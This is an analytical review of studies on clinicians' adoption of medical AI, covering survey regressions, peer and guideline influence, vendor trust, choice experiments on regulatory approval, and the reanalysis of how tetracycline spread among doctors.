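Performance expectancy and social influence each have a correlation of 0.66 with intention, so either alone would account for 44% of the variation in intention. Together they account for only 51%, because they largely overlap. Adding social influence to a model that already includes performance expectancy therefore increases the variation explained by only about 8 percentage points.

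Now suppose that social influence correlates only 0.40 with intention and everything else stays the same. Its coefficient becomes:

(0.40 − 0.66 × 0.7) ÷ 0.51 = −0.062 ÷ 0.51 = −0.12

The coefficient for performance expectancy rises to 0.75. Clinicians who feel more social influence still tend to have stronger intentions to use the software (the correlation is 0.40). But they also tend to think the software more useful, and that alone would predict a correlation of 0.46. The coefficient for social influence is negative (−0.12) because the actual correlation is lower than this. A hospital manager who saw only the negative coefficient might conclude that encouragement from colleagues puts clinicians off, and ask staff who like the software not to promote it.

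The same reversal occurs in real data. In the meta-analysis, effort expectancy (how easy the software seems to use) had a correlation of 0.55 with intention. Its coefficient was 0.08 in a model with the other UTAUT variables, and fell to −0.06 or −0.11 when Dingel and colleagues added trust and either perceived risk or anxiety. These negative coefficients probably don't mean that clinicians prefer software that is hard to use. In Lanzhou, willing respondents gave slightly higher average ratings on both trust scales, yet one of the scales had an odds ratio well below 1 in the regression.

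The coefficient for Saudi nurses could be another reversal of this kind. Alrashed and Alsaheil's tables do not include the nurses' correlation between social influence and intention, which would help to show whether it is. If that correlation was positive, nurses who felt more social influence were more inclined to use AI overall, and the idea that pressure discourages nurses would lose most of its support.

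The drop is smaller in the Chinese national survey. Social influence had a correlation of 0.33 with intention, but also 0.60 with performance expectancy and 0.54 with facilitating conditions. The coefficient that Shi and colleagues publish, 0.02, is probably too low. They describe their coefficients as standardised, but coefficients that small could not account for the 21.6% of variation in intention that they report. When recalculated from the survey's correlations using these three predictors, the coefficient for social influence is about 0.08, a quarter of its correlation with intention, and the three predictors together account for 21% of the variation.

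### Effects that adjustment removes

Adjusting for performance expectancy can also hide a real effect of colleagues. If colleagues convince a radiologist that a program is useful (internalisation, in TAM2), they have caused her intention to use it. But a regression that holds her opinion of the program constant will attribute all of that intention to performance expectancy.

The Saudi result is therefore ambiguous. The near-zero coefficient for social influence and the large one for performance expectancy (0.49) could mean that colleagues have no effect on intention, or that they have a large effect but only by convincing people that AI is useful. Adding trust to the model causes the same difficulty, since a clinician may trust software because her colleagues do.

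But the correlation of 0.66 may exaggerate the effect of colleagues, because a doctor who is keen on AI may assume that her colleagues agree with her, or may mostly talk to the ones who do. All four 2026 surveys questioned people only once, so they can't show whether the doctor's opinion or her colleagues' came first.

The choice of statements for each scale also affects the result. Shi and colleagues used machine learning to predict which physicians would be most willing to use AI, and the most informative answer was whether the hospital promoted it. They counted this statement under facilitating conditions. In the standard UTAUT questionnaire, a statement that the organisation has supported the system counts towards social influence. Similar encouragement from an employer can therefore make social influence look strong in one survey and facilitating conditions in another.

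### Answers from the same person at the same time

Most of these surveys measure social influence and intention to use AI in the same questionnaire, answered by the same person. This can create a correlation between unrelated opinions, called shared-method bias. Some people tend to agree with any statement, and others have a general enthusiasm for AI that affects all their answers, including their guesses about what colleagues think.

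For example, suppose that social influence is unrelated to intention, but that enthusiasm for AI accounts for 30% of the variation in the answers about each. The two sets of answers will then correlate at 0.30. Correcting for unreliability inflates this correlation further, because the correction assumes that errors are random.

The Lanzhou survey has signs of this problem. Its 30 statements about seven factors had a combined internal consistency of 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.5 between statements. Respondents seem to have answered most of the statements according to one general opinion of AI, even though Zhu and colleagues had already excluded people who gave the same rating throughout.

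Researchers could reduce the bias by asking the colleagues themselves what they think of the device, or by measuring social influence some months before they measure intention. They could also replace stated intention with computer records of use.

### Intention and actual use

Only three of the 18 samples in the meta-analysis, totalling 478 people, included a measure of actual use. The corrected correlation between intention and use was very high, at 0.85, but this does not mean that most people who intend to use AI do so. If only the keenest doctors in a hospital have started using a program, intention and use will be closely correlated even if many others intended to use it but have not started.

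The gap between intention and use can be large. Alrashed and Alsaheil cite an earlier nationwide survey in which 73% of physicians and nurses had positive intentions towards medical AI but only 19% used it in practice. In their own survey, 72% intended to use AI and 51% had ever used it. They blame organisations for the difference, since only 37% of respondents thought their employer provided adequate resources and support. This is plausible, but the questions were about medical AI in general, so respondents may have had one product in mind when reporting past use and another when stating their intentions.

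The Austrian survey's results depended on the wording of the question. Kritz and colleagues asked doctors both whether they intended to use AI for breast cancer diagnosis and how likely they were to use it. Doctors whose colleagues considered AI important had stronger intentions (a coefficient of 0.39 on a seven-point scale) but did not rate themselves as more likely to use it (−0.03). Current use of AI predicted likelihood but not intention.

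Lack of access probably explains much of this. Of the 21 non-users who answered the question, 17 said that AI was not available at their workplace. Encouragement from colleagues may make these doctors want the software, but it does not give them what Ajzen calls actual control over whether they use it. The sample is tiny, and a larger one would need to confirm the difference between the two coefficients.

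In the same survey, Kritz and colleagues asked doctors whether their colleagues considered AI important and how much their colleagues' opinion mattered to them. One of Ajzen's less popular ideas, part of his theory of planned behaviour, is to multiply the two answers. Kritz and colleagues entered them as separate predictors instead, and how much colleagues' opinion mattered had no significant effect. That result does not count against the theory, which predicts an effect only for the combination.

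### Guidelines or colleagues

In *Artificial intelligence adoption in French cardiovascular care*, Bouali, Domart and colleagues (2026) distinguished the influence of guidelines from that of colleagues, which a general measure of social influence cannot do. Between December 2024 and March 2025, they surveyed 756 people working in heart care, including 440 cardiologists and 184 allied health professionals such as nurses and radiology technicians. Sixty per cent said they would adopt AI provided guidelines endorsed it, and 25% provided their peers used it successfully. Other respondents saw themselves as pioneers or were sceptical of AI.

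Bouali and colleagues conclude that institutional and scientific validation matters more than imitation of peers. This is the clearest survey evidence that clinicians want to hear from professional bodies, but it has several weaknesses. One is that the category 60% chose covered support from either clinical guidelines or scientific evidence. It would include both a cardiologist who does whatever her specialty society recommends and one who ignores societies and reads the trials herself. The share who would defer to a guideline panel could therefore be well below 60%.

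Respondents also seem to have had to choose a single condition, so someone who chose guidelines might still be reluctant to use a device that everyone else in the department had abandoned. Some may have named evidence because it sounds more respectable than copying colleagues, as the American cardiologists may have done when they discussed the heart pump calculator.

Recruitment may also have biased the answers towards guidelines. The French Society of Cardiology's AI group provided part of the survey's scientific oversight, and the researchers recruited respondents through societies, newsletters and congresses. People who respond to a request from a professional society probably care more than average about what it recommends.

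A table in the article reports that 84.6% of respondents would adopt AI "if colleagues succeed". This row probably combines the shares for guidelines and peers, which add up to about 85%. Only a quarter of respondents named peers, so the table could lead readers to overestimate their influence.

The Austrian doctors' answers gave some support to the French result. When Kritz and colleagues asked what would encourage future use, physicians said that guideline recommendations and scientific evidence would strengthen their trust in the accuracy of AI, mentioning the two together, as in the French result.

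### Validation in the American survey

The American Medical Association's 2026 survey of 1,692 physicians found that over 80% used AI in their work. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* reports that the association's earlier surveys found 38% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. Physicians in the 2026 survey used AI mostly for documents and summaries, so this growth is weak evidence about their use of AI medical devices.

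In the 2026 survey, 88% of physicians rated validation of safety and efficacy as important. This rating is easy to give, since it would be strange for a doctor to call safety unimportant. It also does not show whose validation a physician would accept, which might be FDA clearance or a study from her own hospital.

A more informative question would have physicians choose between two hypothetical devices, one endorsed by a specialty society and the other slightly more accurate but not endorsed. Their choices would show how much accuracy they would give up for the society's approval.

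### Trust in vendors

In several surveys, clinicians trusted companies less than public and professional institutions, although the questions were usually not about the quality of a device.

*Doctors distrust tech companies to regulate clinical AI* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a survey, published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, that asked 335 health professionals about large language models, the technology behind chatbots. About two-thirds wanted professional medical associations to regulate these models, and 29% favoured regulation by technology companies. Two-thirds also had no confidence in existing oversight. The respondents came from a mailing list about health innovation, and more than three-quarters worked in the northeastern United States.

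The result shows considerable respect for professional associations, at least among clinicians interested in innovation. But a doctor can object to a company regulating itself and still believe what it says about its product. In the United States, professional associations have no legal power to keep a product off the market, so respondents were wishing for a different system.

Distrust was much stronger in Norway. *Is accuracy enough?* (Dunker, Bergsjø and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 64 people who work in clinical neurophysiology, which measures the electrical activity of the brain, nerves and muscles. The survey asked which organisations they trusted to store and use health data securely, lawfully and ethically when training AI.

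| Organisation | Share of staff who trusted it with health data |
|---|---|
| Public healthcare providers | 78% |
| Universities and research institutions | 71% |
| Private healthcare providers | 31% |
| Industry or commercial suppliers | 8% |

Only about five of the 64 respondents trusted commercial suppliers. Trust in private healthcare providers was also low, which suggests that respondents objected to commercial motives in general and not just to software companies. Norwegians have unusually high trust in public institutions, so the gap in trust between public and commercial organisations may be smaller elsewhere.

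A clinician might suspect a company of misusing patient records but still trust its software to read a nerve test accurately. Dunker and colleagues came closer to measuring trust in accuracy when they asked staff what would increase their trust in an AI system. Half said that development in Norway or elsewhere in Europe would, but only 9% said the same of development in other parts of the world. Some also wrote that bad experiences with one AI system had reduced their trust in AI more broadly, so one vendor's poor product can reduce trust in its competitors' products.

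Radiologists make a similar distinction between device developers. In the interview study *From resistance to reliance* (2026), 16 of 18 said that the institution behind an AI system affected their trust, and they tended to prefer universities and other non-commercial developers to companies. This preference is hard to act on because companies sell most AI devices. A hospital can more easily ask for an evaluation by a university than find a device sold by one.

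None of these surveys measured whether distrust of vendors reduces use. A doctor may distrust a vendor but still open its alerts every day because her hospital bought the software and her colleagues find it reliable.

### Junior and senior doctors

The meta-analysis offers only weak evidence against UTAUT's prediction that social influence matters more to older users. The correlation between social influence and intention was about 0.1 lower for every ten-year increase in a sample's average age, but this result comes from only four samples. It also compares average ages across samples, so it cannot show that older clinicians within a hospital were less open to influence than younger ones.

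In the French survey, the odds of making adoption depend on guidelines or peers were about half as high for respondents over 40 as for younger ones, after adjustment for training, profession and other characteristics. The odds were less than half as high for men as for women. The measure combines guidelines with peers, so it doesn't show whether younger staff are more likely to copy colleagues or just more inclined to wait for a guideline.

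Age is also a poor substitute for rank. A 45-year-old nurse may have less authority than a 35-year-old consultant, and a junior doctor may follow her seniors because they write her references, whatever her age. Shi and colleagues examined rank more directly by testing whether the effect of social influence depended on a physician's professional title, and found no significant difference. However, 73% of their respondents held senior titles and only 51 of the 4,024 were junior or had no grade, so the comparison was almost entirely between senior and mid-level physicians. More than 90% of respondents were willing to use AI, so there was little variation in willingness for rank or any other factor to explain.

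The Austrian survey has a similar gap, as only two of its 46 respondents were doctors in training. Doctors aged 50 or over had less favourable attitudes to AI and thought themselves less likely to use it. This finding concerns their opinion of AI, not their response to colleagues, but their opinion could still affect juniors. If juniors follow senior doctors who are less keen on a device, they may not use it even when they like it themselves.

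Older clinicians do not necessarily use AI less. In the French survey, 26% of respondents over 40 used it at least weekly, compared with 22% of younger ones, and regular use was most common among people in their fifties. After adjustment for training, research work and other characteristics, however, the over-40s had lower odds of regular use. The unadjusted figures would be more useful to a department head planning to introduce a device, because they describe the staff as they are, including the training and research experience they have gained by that age.

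## Experiments on peer judgement, suppliers and regulatory approval

Surveying clinicians once cannot show whether colleagues changed their views. Randomly assigning clinicians to read different versions of the same scenario gives better evidence, because the groups are alike on average and any difference in their answers beyond chance comes from the version they read. However, the doctor, patient and device in these scenarios are usually imaginary.

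### How clinicians rate a physician who uses AI

Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins to rate a fictional physician. The group included 178 physicians, 28 residents and fellows, and 60 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Each participant read one of three short accounts in which the physician assessed a patient with diabetes and made the same recommendation, a new drug to lower blood sugar. One account did not mention AI. In another, the physician used generative AI as the main tool for making the decision, and in the third, only as "an additional level of verification".

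| Average rating | No AI | AI as a check | AI as main tool | Share of the penalty avoided by using AI as a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical skill (1 to 7) | 5.93 | 4.99 | 3.79 | 56% |
| Competence (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 4.94 | 3.71 | 54% |
| Quality of the healthcare experience (1 to 5 stars) | 4.48 | 3.72 | 3.08 | 46% |

Participants rated the physician who relied on AI 2.14 points lower for skill than the one who did not use it, a gap of about 1.5 standard deviations. The version of the story they read accounted for a quarter of the variation in their skill ratings (a partial eta squared of 0.25), which is a large effect for a small change to the story. Using AI as a check roughly halved the gap, to 0.94 points, or about 0.6 standard deviations.

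The skill score averaged two ratings, of how well the physician managed the case and of how appropriate the new drug was. Participants probably thought less of the drug when AI was involved, although the drug and the patient were the same. Otherwise, the case-management rating would have had to fall by more than four points on a seven-point scale to produce the lower skill score.

Yang and colleagues conclude that clinicians see generative AI as beneficial but give lower ratings to colleagues who use it. Their data support the first part of that conclusion only weakly. On a 7-point scale with a midpoint of 4, participants gave generative AI an average of 4.30 for helping to ensure an accurate assessment, and gave 4.96 to a hypothetical version customised for Johns Hopkins.

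Medical Economics (2025) quotes Dai describing the low ratings as a "kind of stigma" that may be an obstacle to better care. The ratings could also reflect a reasonable judgement. In August 2024, when the survey opened, a clinician had some reason to doubt a physician who left a routine diabetes decision to generative AI. The lower ratings for a physician who used AI only to verify the decision are harder to justify, though some participants may have wondered why such an ordinary decision needed verifying.

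The experiment also had no version in which the physician asked a colleague or looked up a guideline, so some of the penalty may be for seeking help of any kind. Yang and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who sought advice seemed less competent even when the advice improved their decisions. Some evidence suggests that physicians face an extra penalty for using a computer, at least from patients. Kornowicz and colleagues cite studies in which patients had less trust in physicians who used computer-aided diagnosis than in those who consulted a colleague.

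### From a diabetes vignette to an imaging device

A clinician who expects ratings like these has a reason to keep quiet about using AI, or to say she used it only to check her decision, because her reputation affects whether other doctors refer patients to her. If many clinicians hid their use, each would underestimate the descriptive norm, which is how common AI use is among their colleagues.

The experiment does not show that clinicians behave this way. Participants rated a stranger from one short account, whereas real colleagues have usually seen much more of each other's work. The sample may also be unusual, because only about 7% of the roughly 4,000 clinicians Yang and colleagues invited through a mailing list completed the survey. Another 123 people started but did not finish.

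The penalty may be smaller for a cleared imaging device. The fictional physician was using generative AI, which the FDA had not authorised in any device. The physician had also chosen to use it. When a hospital installs triage software that analyses every scan, colleagues can infer little about a radiologist from her use of it. Choosing a drug is also a larger part of a physician's judgement than deciding which scan to read first.

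The higher score for a customised tool suggests that hospital backing might reduce the penalty, but that score was for the tool's usefulness, not for the physician who used it. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with an FDA-cleared device that the whole department uses.

Colleagues might also think less of a radiologist who ignores an imaging device. If she dismisses an alert and the patient turns out to have appendicitis, the record will show that the software was right. Yang and colleagues did not include a physician who rejected AI advice, so their results cannot show which mistake would damage her reputation more.

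### Regret, blame and what others usually do

Clinicians may also avoid AI because they expect to regret using it if something goes wrong. In the consulting experiment by Kornowicz and colleagues, 245 participants rated their regret about the report on a five-point scale. Participants who had used AI reported 1.14 points more regret than those who had asked a senior analyst when the firm usually asked the analyst. This difference fell by almost half, to 0.62 points, when the firm usually used AI.

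In this experiment, choosing AI affected regret more than three times as much as going against the norm (0.89 points compared with 0.25). Kornowicz and colleagues report that in earlier experiments by Bogard and Shu, breaking the norm mattered more than using an algorithm, and people who followed a norm of using the algorithm came to favour it.

Bogard and Shu used medical decisions and sports bets, in which a bad outcome may matter more than an unhappy client. If the stakes explain the difference, colleagues' behaviour should matter more in a hospital than in the imaginary consulting firm. But the two teams also measured regret with different questions, which Kornowicz and colleagues suggest as another explanation.

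In a 2018 experiment by Alexander and colleagues, seeing other people use an algorithm increased adoption more than learning how accurate it was. A hospital might therefore persuade more staff to use a device if it shows them how many colleagues use it as well as how accurate it is. However, the participants were not choosing a medical device for patients, and clinicians have more training in judging accuracy figures.

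Participants in the regret experiment also explained the choice in their own words, and many shifted the blame. Those who had consulted the senior analyst when AI was the norm often blamed the analyst for the bad report. Participants blamed technology less than people, so those who had used AI were less able to shift responsibility. A colleague's second opinion may similarly protect a doctor in a way that an AI result does not.

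Research on juries offers a reason to follow the norm other than avoiding regret. Kornowicz and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Miller and McFarland as evidence that juries award more compensation when harm follows unusual circumstances than normal ones. This fits the Singapore doctor's belief that wide use of a tool protects its users in court. It also suggests that the legal risk could shift as a device spreads, because relying on it would be unusual for the first doctor in a department, but ignoring it would be unusual once everyone else used it.

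That prediction comes from compensation cases in general, not cases about AI. An experiment with mock jurors can test it if researchers vary both the AI's advice and the doctor's response. Suppose the AI recommends the standard treatment and the doctor gives an unusual one instead. Jurors who blame her may object to the treatment rather than to her disagreement with the AI. A second version, in which the AI recommends the unusual treatment and the doctor follows its advice, would help separate these explanations.

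### How a discrete choice experiment works

In a discrete choice experiment, participants can't simply say that accuracy, price and a trustworthy supplier are all important. They have to give up some of one to get more of another. Researchers describe two or more hypothetical products by the same features, such as price and accuracy, and ask which one the participant would choose. They repeat the question several times, varying the features.

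The analysis assumes that each product has a value to the participant, called its utility, which is the sum of the values of its features plus a random part:

utility = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + random part

Each x records whether the product has a certain feature, or how much of it, and each β is the weight that participants give to that feature. Researchers estimate the weights that best account for the choices. In the usual model, the probability of choosing product A over doing without is:

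P(A) = e^V(A) ÷ (e^V(A) + e^V(none))

Here V(A) is the sum of the weighted features of product A, V(none) is the estimated value of choosing nothing, and e is about 2.718.

Researchers can convert the weights into money if price is one of the features. If saving time adds 0.8 to a product's value and each extra euro subtracts 0.16, participants would pay up to about five euros for the time saved.

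### German radiologists choosing a supplier

von Wedel and Hagist (2022), in *Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools*, used this method with 114 radiologists in Germany. Each radiologist made ten choices between two hypothetical AI tools, with the option of taking neither. The tools varied in supplier, application, quality, time saved and price per scan. The supplier was a scanner manufacturer, a company that sells software for managing radiology images and records, or an AI start-up.

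The least attractive combination of features had a value of −2.57, and choosing neither tool had a value of −1.45. The probability that a radiologist would take this tool over nothing was therefore:

0.076 ÷ (0.076 + 0.235) = 25%

The weights that von Wedel and Hagist published also give the effect of improving one feature of this tool at a time.

| Change to the least attractive tool | Probability of choosing it over nothing |
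|---|---|
| No change | 25% |
| Supplier is a start-up instead of a radiology software company | 28% |
| Better quality instead of the same | 35% |
| Marks lesions on routine scans instead of shortening MRI scans | 39% |
| Saves 50% of the time instead of 10% | 43% |
| Costs €3 per scan instead of €9 | 46% |

The supplier made little difference, and the overall effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). Von Wedel and Hagist call this good news for start-ups, but radiologists in the experiment were told how good each tool was, so they did not need to infer its quality from the supplier. Buyers who have to rely on a supplier's own accuracy claims would have more reason to care who the supplier is.

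The choice of suppliers was also narrow. All three were companies, so the experiment could not detect the preference for universities that other radiologists have expressed in interviews. None had a name, a record of good support or an existing contract with the radiologist's practice. Some NHS trusts favoured suppliers they already worked with for these practical reasons.

The radiologists valued a 50% time saving, compared with 10%, at €5.16 per scan, and better quality at €3.02. These values depend on the range of options, so they don't mean that the radiologists cared more about time than about patients. Von Wedel and Hagist originally included a tool of worse quality, but removed it because the radiologists who helped to develop the experiment avoided it whatever its other features. If they had kept it, quality would probably have appeared more important than time.

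Almost three-quarters of the participants worked in outpatient practices, where German insurers pay by volume, so saving time can increase income. They joined through the mailing lists of two professional associations, and 46% already used AI. The modelled 81% probability that a participant would choose an average tool is therefore probably too high for German radiologists in general.

### Mammography in the United States

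*Radiologist preferences for artificial intelligence-based decision support during screening mammography interpretation* (2022) reports an experiment with 66 American radiologists, out of 150 invited. Each participant made eight choices about software that detects breast cancer and eight about software that predicts a woman's risk of it. Each time, they could choose one of two tools or screening without AI.

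For cancer detection, the radiologists preferred software that balanced missed cancers against false alarms, catching 94% of cancers while marking fewer than 25% of examinations. They also wanted the marks to appear only after they had finished their own reading. This resembles the use of AI as a check in the Johns Hopkins experiment, although the radiologists may just want to avoid being biased by the marks.

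Depending on the tool, 46% to 60% of the radiologists intended to adopt any version offered. Another 26% to 33% were enthusiastic about AI but lost interest if a tool's features did not suit them. A colleague's recommendation may do little to persuade a radiologist in this second group if the software shows its marks at the wrong moment.

Primary care doctors advise women about screening and may have to explain the results, though they do not interpret the mammograms. *Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 91 American primary care providers chose between AI systems for breast screening. Effectiveness influenced their choices most. The experiment also varied features related to explanation, fairness, uncertainty and interaction with the system, but not regulatory approval or endorsement.

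### Approval and endorsement in experiments with clinicians

The review by Zhang and colleagues covers 27 studies, published in English up to March 2026, which report 28 discrete choice experiments on AI in healthcare. Seven of the studies, with eight experiments between them, involved health professionals. Effectiveness was the most important feature in four of these eight experiments. None of the eight appears to have varied whether a regulator had approved the tool or a professional body had endorsed it.

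Only one of the clinician experiments included a feature that Zhang and colleagues classified as "governance". In *Developing mHealth to the Context and Valuation of Injured Patients and Professionals*, by Houwen, Vugts and colleagues (2022), 109 Dutch trauma surgeons chose between versions of an app that would give patients information about their recovery. Identifying the local hospital on the app multiplied the odds of a surgeon choosing that version by 1.7, while access to the app's data through the electronic patient record multiplied the odds by 3.3.

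The surgeons preferred an app that carried their own hospital's identity. This does not show that they would follow a hospital's judgement that a device is accurate. They may have thought that a familiar name would reassure patients, who would have been the app's main users.

The review's categories are broad, so an endorsement could have been classified as something else. The supplier in the German experiment, for example, seems to have been classified under "presentation format". But according to the papers on the German radiologists and Dutch surgeons, neither experiment varied regulatory approval or a professional society's endorsement. Neither feature was on the list of seven from which von Wedel and Hagist selected five for the German experiment.

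*Understanding Physician’s Perspectives on AI in Health Care*, a protocol for another planned experiment, has the same omission. About 420 American physicians would respond to a hypothetical case involving AI decision support. The experiment would vary the clinical risk, the amount of information about the AI and the certainty of its output.

These studies therefore provide no experimental estimate of how much FDA clearance or a specialty society's endorsement changes clinicians' choice of an AI device. One reason may be that clearance is difficult to vary realistically, because vendors would not normally offer an American hospital an imaging product that the FDA had refused to clear. An endorsement would be easier to vary, because a specialty society could plausibly endorse one cleared device and not another.

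### Patients and FDA approval

Experiments with patients have varied whether an AI tool had regulatory approval, which gives indirect evidence about clinicians. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 American adults to imagine visiting a clinic about a rash, where an AI program would analyse a photograph and suggest a diagnosis. Each participant made six choices, each between two versions of the visit.

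Bracic and colleagues report the average marginal component effect (AMCE) of each feature, which is the change in the probability of choosing a visit when that feature changes, averaged over all the combinations of the other features in the experiment. FDA approval had an AMCE of 0.111, meaning that it raised this probability by 11.1 percentage points. Participants had to choose one visit from each pair, and half of all visits had FDA approval, so they chose about 56% of the visits with approval and 44% of those without.

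| Feature | Compared with | AMCE |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 0.325 |
| AI as good as a specialist | Worse than a general practitioner | 0.248 |
| AI as good as a general practitioner | Worse than a general practitioner | 0.191 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | 0.184 |
| Representative training data | No information about the data | 0.119 |
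| FDA approval | No approval | 0.111 |
| Mayo Clinic certification | No certification | 0.111 |
| Local hospital certification | No certification | 0.078 |

Bracic and colleagues describe above-specialist performance as nearly three times as important as FDA approval, but that comparison uses a program worse than a general practitioner as its baseline. Improving the program from a general practitioner's level to better than a specialist's raised the probability by 0.134, only slightly more than approval did. A hospital is unlikely to consider a program it knows is worse than a general practitioner, so the 0.134 figure may better reflect the choice it faces.

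Approval also had this effect when participants had been told how well the program performed. They may have doubted the stated performance, or valued approval as a guarantee of something else, such as safety or oversight. Patients who are not given performance figures might rely on approval more.

Certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known American medical centre, had the same effect as FDA approval. The local hospital's certification had a smaller effect, even though a local check is the one most likely to show whether a program works on that hospital's patients. Clinicians might rank the two certifications differently, since they know more about how their hospital tests its devices.

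### Approval and expert endorsement on a label

Zhu (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, examined regulatory approval separately from endorsement by medical experts. In the study, 340 American patients compared 16 pairs of labels for a hypothetical smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. They said which device they would trust more and which they would be more likely to use.

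| Information on the label | Effect on trust (percentage points) | Effect on willingness to use (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory approval | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| High instead of low performance | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Oversight by a health professional | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Benefit over usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Expert endorsement | 7.3 | 9.0 |

Regulatory approval had the largest effect on trust but only the fourth largest on willingness to use the device. A patient can believe that an approved device is sound and still see no reason to wear it. Expert endorsement had a smaller effect than approval on both measures, but the medical experts were unspecified. Endorsement from a named specialty society or the patient's own cardiologist might have had more influence.

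Patients also rated labels one at a time, which is closer to how they would encounter a device in practice. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* reports that mentioning approval multiplied the odds of a higher intention-to-use rating by 1.73 and made patients less likely to have doubts or want a second opinion. Endorsement multiplied the odds of a higher rating for trust in the device's results by 1.30.

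Regulatory approval raised willingness to use the device by 19.9 percentage points among patients with high health literacy and by 5.8 points among the rest. The effect of high performance differed between the groups in a similar way, so patients with high health literacy may have read the labels more carefully.

Clinicians would presumably also read such labels carefully, but those who know how clearance differs from drug approval may give clearance less weight than these patients gave approval.

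## Adoption data that try to separate colleagues from sales effort

Unlike experiments with an imaginary device, records of prescriptions, operations and purchases show what clinicians did with a real product, but they rarely show why. Doctors who know each other may adopt something new at about the same time because they copy each other, because they have similar tastes or because the same sales representative visited them all.

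### Two hospitals and one sales representative

Suppose that two hospitals, A and B, each have eight radiologists, who know their own colleagues but nobody at the other hospital. Both hospitals offer the same optional AI program. A sales representative visits every radiologist at A in January and February but never goes to B. After each visit, a radiologist not yet using the program has a 50% chance of starting, whatever her colleagues do. Nobody starts without a visit.

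| Month | Hospital | Representative visits | Not yet using the program | Start using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | A | Yes | 8 | 4 |
| January | B | No | 8 | 0 |
| February | A | Yes | 4 | 2 |
| February | B | No | 8 | 0 |

In February, two of the four radiologists whose colleagues already used the program started using it too, while none of the eight without such colleagues did. The visits explain this pattern, and nobody in this example copies a colleague, but a researcher who did not know about the visits would conclude that radiologists copy each other. At hospital A, half of the radiologists not yet using the program started in January, when they had nobody to copy, and half of the rest started in February, when they had colleagues to copy.

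The same numbers could arise without a representative if hospital A tends to recruit people who like new technology. They could also arise if the representative persuaded the first four radiologists, who then persuaded the next two, in which case sales effort and colleagues both mattered.

Van den Bulte and Lilien (2001), in *Medical Innovation Revisited*, quote an illustration from the sociologist Max Weber. If people in a street all put up their umbrellas when a shower starts, they are reacting to the rain and not to each other.

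### Tetracycline in four Illinois towns

The best-known study of how doctors take up a new product concerns tetracycline, an antibiotic that Lederle launched in November 1953. The sociologists James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied its spread in Bloomington, Galesburg, Peoria and Quincy, according to the market research magazine Quirk's. Pfizer, which also sold tetracycline, sponsored the work. It wanted to know whether to keep advertising in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, and the researchers turned this question into a study of social networks.

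For the book *Medical Innovation* (1966), interviewers asked 228 doctors to name up to three colleagues with whom they discussed medical practice and up to three from whom they sought advice. The researchers used prescription records to date each of 125 general practitioners' first prescription of the drug being studied, so the dates did not depend on anyone's memory. The book became the standard example of social contagion, in which one person's adoption makes an acquaintance's adoption more likely.

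Van den Bulte and Lilien doubted that doctors had much need to consult each other about tetracycline. It resembled antibiotics they already used, had fewer side effects and cost patients the same. Doctors could also soon see whether it had worked. Lederle budgeted for 105 promotional mailings to every physician in the country in the first year, about two a week.

The doctors' own accounts, which Van den Bulte and Lilien took from the original reports, suggest that sales representatives and colleagues influenced them at different stages.

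| Source | Credited with the original influence | Credited with the most influence | First source of information | Last source before adopting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales representatives | 57% | 38% | 52% | 5% |
| Direct mail | 18% | 8% | 22% | 14% |
| Journal articles | 7% | 23% | 6% | 21% |
| Colleagues | 7% | 20% | 10% | 28% |

Representatives were by far the most common first source, and colleagues were the most common last one. A doctor might have heard of the drug from Lederle and then asked a colleague before prescribing it. The doctors were relying on memory, though, and may not have known what influenced them.

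### The reanalysis

To test for contagion, Van den Bulte and Lilien estimated each doctor's chance of adopting tetracycline in a given month if she had not already done so:

chance of adopting = F(a × other factors + b × exposure to colleagues)

F converts the sum into a probability. Exposure is the share of a doctor's contacts who had already prescribed the drug, so a doctor has an exposure of 0.5 if two of her four contacts had prescribed it. The other factors included age, the number of journals the doctor received and whether she thought keeping up with science mattered more than spending extra time with patients. A positive b means doctors with more exposure were more likely to adopt the drug.

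The analysis covered 121 doctors over 17 months, and 105 had adopted by the end. It also used a second kind of exposure from an earlier reanalysis, *Social Contagion and Innovation*, in which Burt (1987) asked whether doctors follow the people they talk to or those in a similar position in the network, with whom they may compete for status.

Van den Bulte and Lilien then added something that earlier analyses had left out. They counted the pages of tetracycline advertising in three widely read medical magazines and assumed that the effect of an advertisement fades by a quarter each month:

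advertising stock = this month's pages + 0.75 × last month's stock

Ten pages in each of two months would therefore give a stock of 10 and then 17.5.

| Measure of exposure | b without advertising | b with advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contacts, new measure | 0.64 | −0.16 |
| Direct contacts, Burt's measure | 1.18 | 0.53 |
| Similar position, new measure | 0.98 | −0.44 |
| Similar position, Burt's measure | 0.81 | 0.03 |

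The odds of adopting were two to three times as high for doctors with the most exposure as for those with none when the model left out advertising. Once advertising was included, none of the four estimates of exposure's effect differed significantly from zero. Lederle's advertising had a significant effect in all four models, and the odds of adoption were roughly 2.7 to 4.3 times as high at its peak as with no advertising. Van den Bulte and Lilien concluded that the earlier evidence of contagion was spurious.

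That conclusion is stronger than their data allow. They had no record of which doctors the representatives visited, so they gave every doctor the same advertising score in any given month. Lederle's advertising grew over the same months as the number of prescribers, and its correlation with the four measures of exposure was between 0.68 and 0.80. Anything else that grew during those months, including general talk among doctors about how well the drug worked, could have produced the same result. The reanalysis shows only that, within any one month, doctors with more exposure were not detectably more likely to adopt than those with less.

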